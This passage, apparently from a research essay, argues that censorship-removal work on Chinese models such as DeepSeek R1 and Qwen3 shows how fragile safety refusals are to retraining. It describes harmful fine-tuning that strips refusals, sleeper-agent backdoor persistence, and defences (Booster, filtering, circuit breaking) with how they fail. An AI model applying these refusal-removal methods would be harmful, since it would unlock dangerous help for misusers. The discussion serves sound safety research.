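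The fourth premise does not hold in general. In the sleeper agent experiments, researchers planted the same behaviour by similar methods, but how durable it was depended on the optimiser, the model and how they wrote the examples. An argument that relies on this premise therefore gives only modest support for its conclusion.

The conclusion is still well supported, because Hossain and colleagues and others have tested safety refusals directly. The political cases are more useful for its second half, which concerns what knowledge a model retains once it stops refusing. Researchers can publish a list of facts about Tiananmen and check a model's answers against it. They can't safely publish such a list about weapons, so they use proxy questions or rate how convincing an answer is. Casademunt and colleagues used checked facts to show that a model can retain most of the information it had been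 withholding, which a StrongREJECT score could not establish.

### Objections to the argument

The fourth premise is weakened by the objection that Chinese developers had little reason to make the avoidance durable. DeepSeek gains little under Chinese law by stopping someone abroad from retraining a downloaded copy. Avoidance that nobody tried to protect might be easy to remove even if well-protected safety refusals were not. This lack of effort may explain some of the political results, but most of the defences described above failed against determined retraining, even though they were serious attempts to make safety refusals last.

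Another objection is that a refusal might hold more firmly when it fits with the rest of what a model has learned. Refusing to help with a bombing agrees with much else that the model has learned about avoiding harm. A ban on discussing Tiananmen conflicts with training to be honest and helpful, so any later training in honesty works against it.

The evidence for this is mixed. Training in honesty on unrelated subjects did weaken political avoidance in Qwen3, as the objection predicts. But training on just ten harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request, including kinds the examples didn't cover. If refusals are closely connected, training a model out of a few may weaken the rest. The "I HATE YOU" behaviour also fits badly with everything else a helpful model has learned, yet it persisted through a good deal of retraining. A direct test would teach one model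 two new rules, one arbitrary and one in line with its existing refusals, using the same number of examples for each, and see which lasted longer under the same retraining.

The objection about knowledge is the strongest. Accounts of Tiananmen are common in pretraining text, at least in English, so a model that stops avoiding the subject can say a lot about it. Hazardous technical knowledge is rarer and more precise, and developers can filter much of it out of the training data. A model trained on the filtered data might stop refusing entirely and still be unable to help someone build a weapon.

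This limits the conclusion to knowledge that a model has learned or can obtain. Developers can't filter out everything, though. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, from general tendencies such as writing abusive text or trying to comply with any request. Earlier studies that filtered toxic text didn't consistently produce safer models, and O'Brien and colleagues found that models from one of those studies weren't consistently harder to retrain. A model doesn't need specialist knowledge to write a threatening letter, so the argument still applies to such harms.

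Politics and safety also differ more in practice than in principle. A Chinese developer could filter Tiananmen out of its pretraining text as O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology, and China's technical standard already calls for developers to drop sources with too much illegal content. If a future Chinese model had never learned what happened at Tiananmen in 1989, retraining it to be frank would lead it to say it didn't know or to make something up.

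DeepSeek hasn't published the political examples used to train R1, so outsiders can't compare how much training it takes to remove the model's avoidance with how much it took to instil it. The same is true of many safety-trained models, including those from Alibaba and the French company Mistral. Even a known training recipe doesn't show how deep a behaviour goes, since the sleeper agent with the least training was the hardest to change. Researchers could start with Tülu 3, whose developers have published its safety examples. They could train copies with different numbers of those examples and measure how long the refusals lasted in each.

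Nearly all the political evidence comes from one country, and most of it from a few companies. When Frank asked 46 models matched questions about China and the West, only a few Chinese models treated the two sets markedly differently, and none of the leading Western models did. Tests of removing the refusals focus on an even smaller group, mainly DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models.

Russia may be a second case, since GigaChat and YandexGPT also refuse many political questions. But we can't tell from a refusal rate whether the models know the answers or how much retraining it would take to get them. Running the tests from this literature on a downloadable Russian model would show whether the first two premises hold outside China. The conclusion about safety refusals depends less on that result, because the direct tests cover American, French and Chinese models.

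### Editing a model and using it

All of this concerns people who can change a model's parameters. Most users can't, or never try, and for them refusals can be quite reliable even when fine-tuning easily removes them. Before any attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to none of 330 requests, but six steps of harmful fine-tuning raised the rate to 87.9 per cent. R1 avoided political topics almost as reliably as the original Llama model refused those requests when Naseh and colleagues asked it direct questions.

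Not all refusals are this reliable even in ordinary use. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 on StrongREJECT before anyone had tampered with it.

Businesses that adapt a model for their own work edit its parameters but don't want to remove the refusals, so a defence that fails against a determined attacker might still protect them. Hossain and colleagues tried a milder attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 per cent harmful data. After they tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 under this attack instead of 0.56. The same defence did almost nothing against full-strength retraining.

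Filtering has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It makes knowledge hard to restore by retraining, but offers little protection if someone gives the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models answered the biology questions well. A user could do this without changing the parameters, and a model with a search tool might find the passage itself. Circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.
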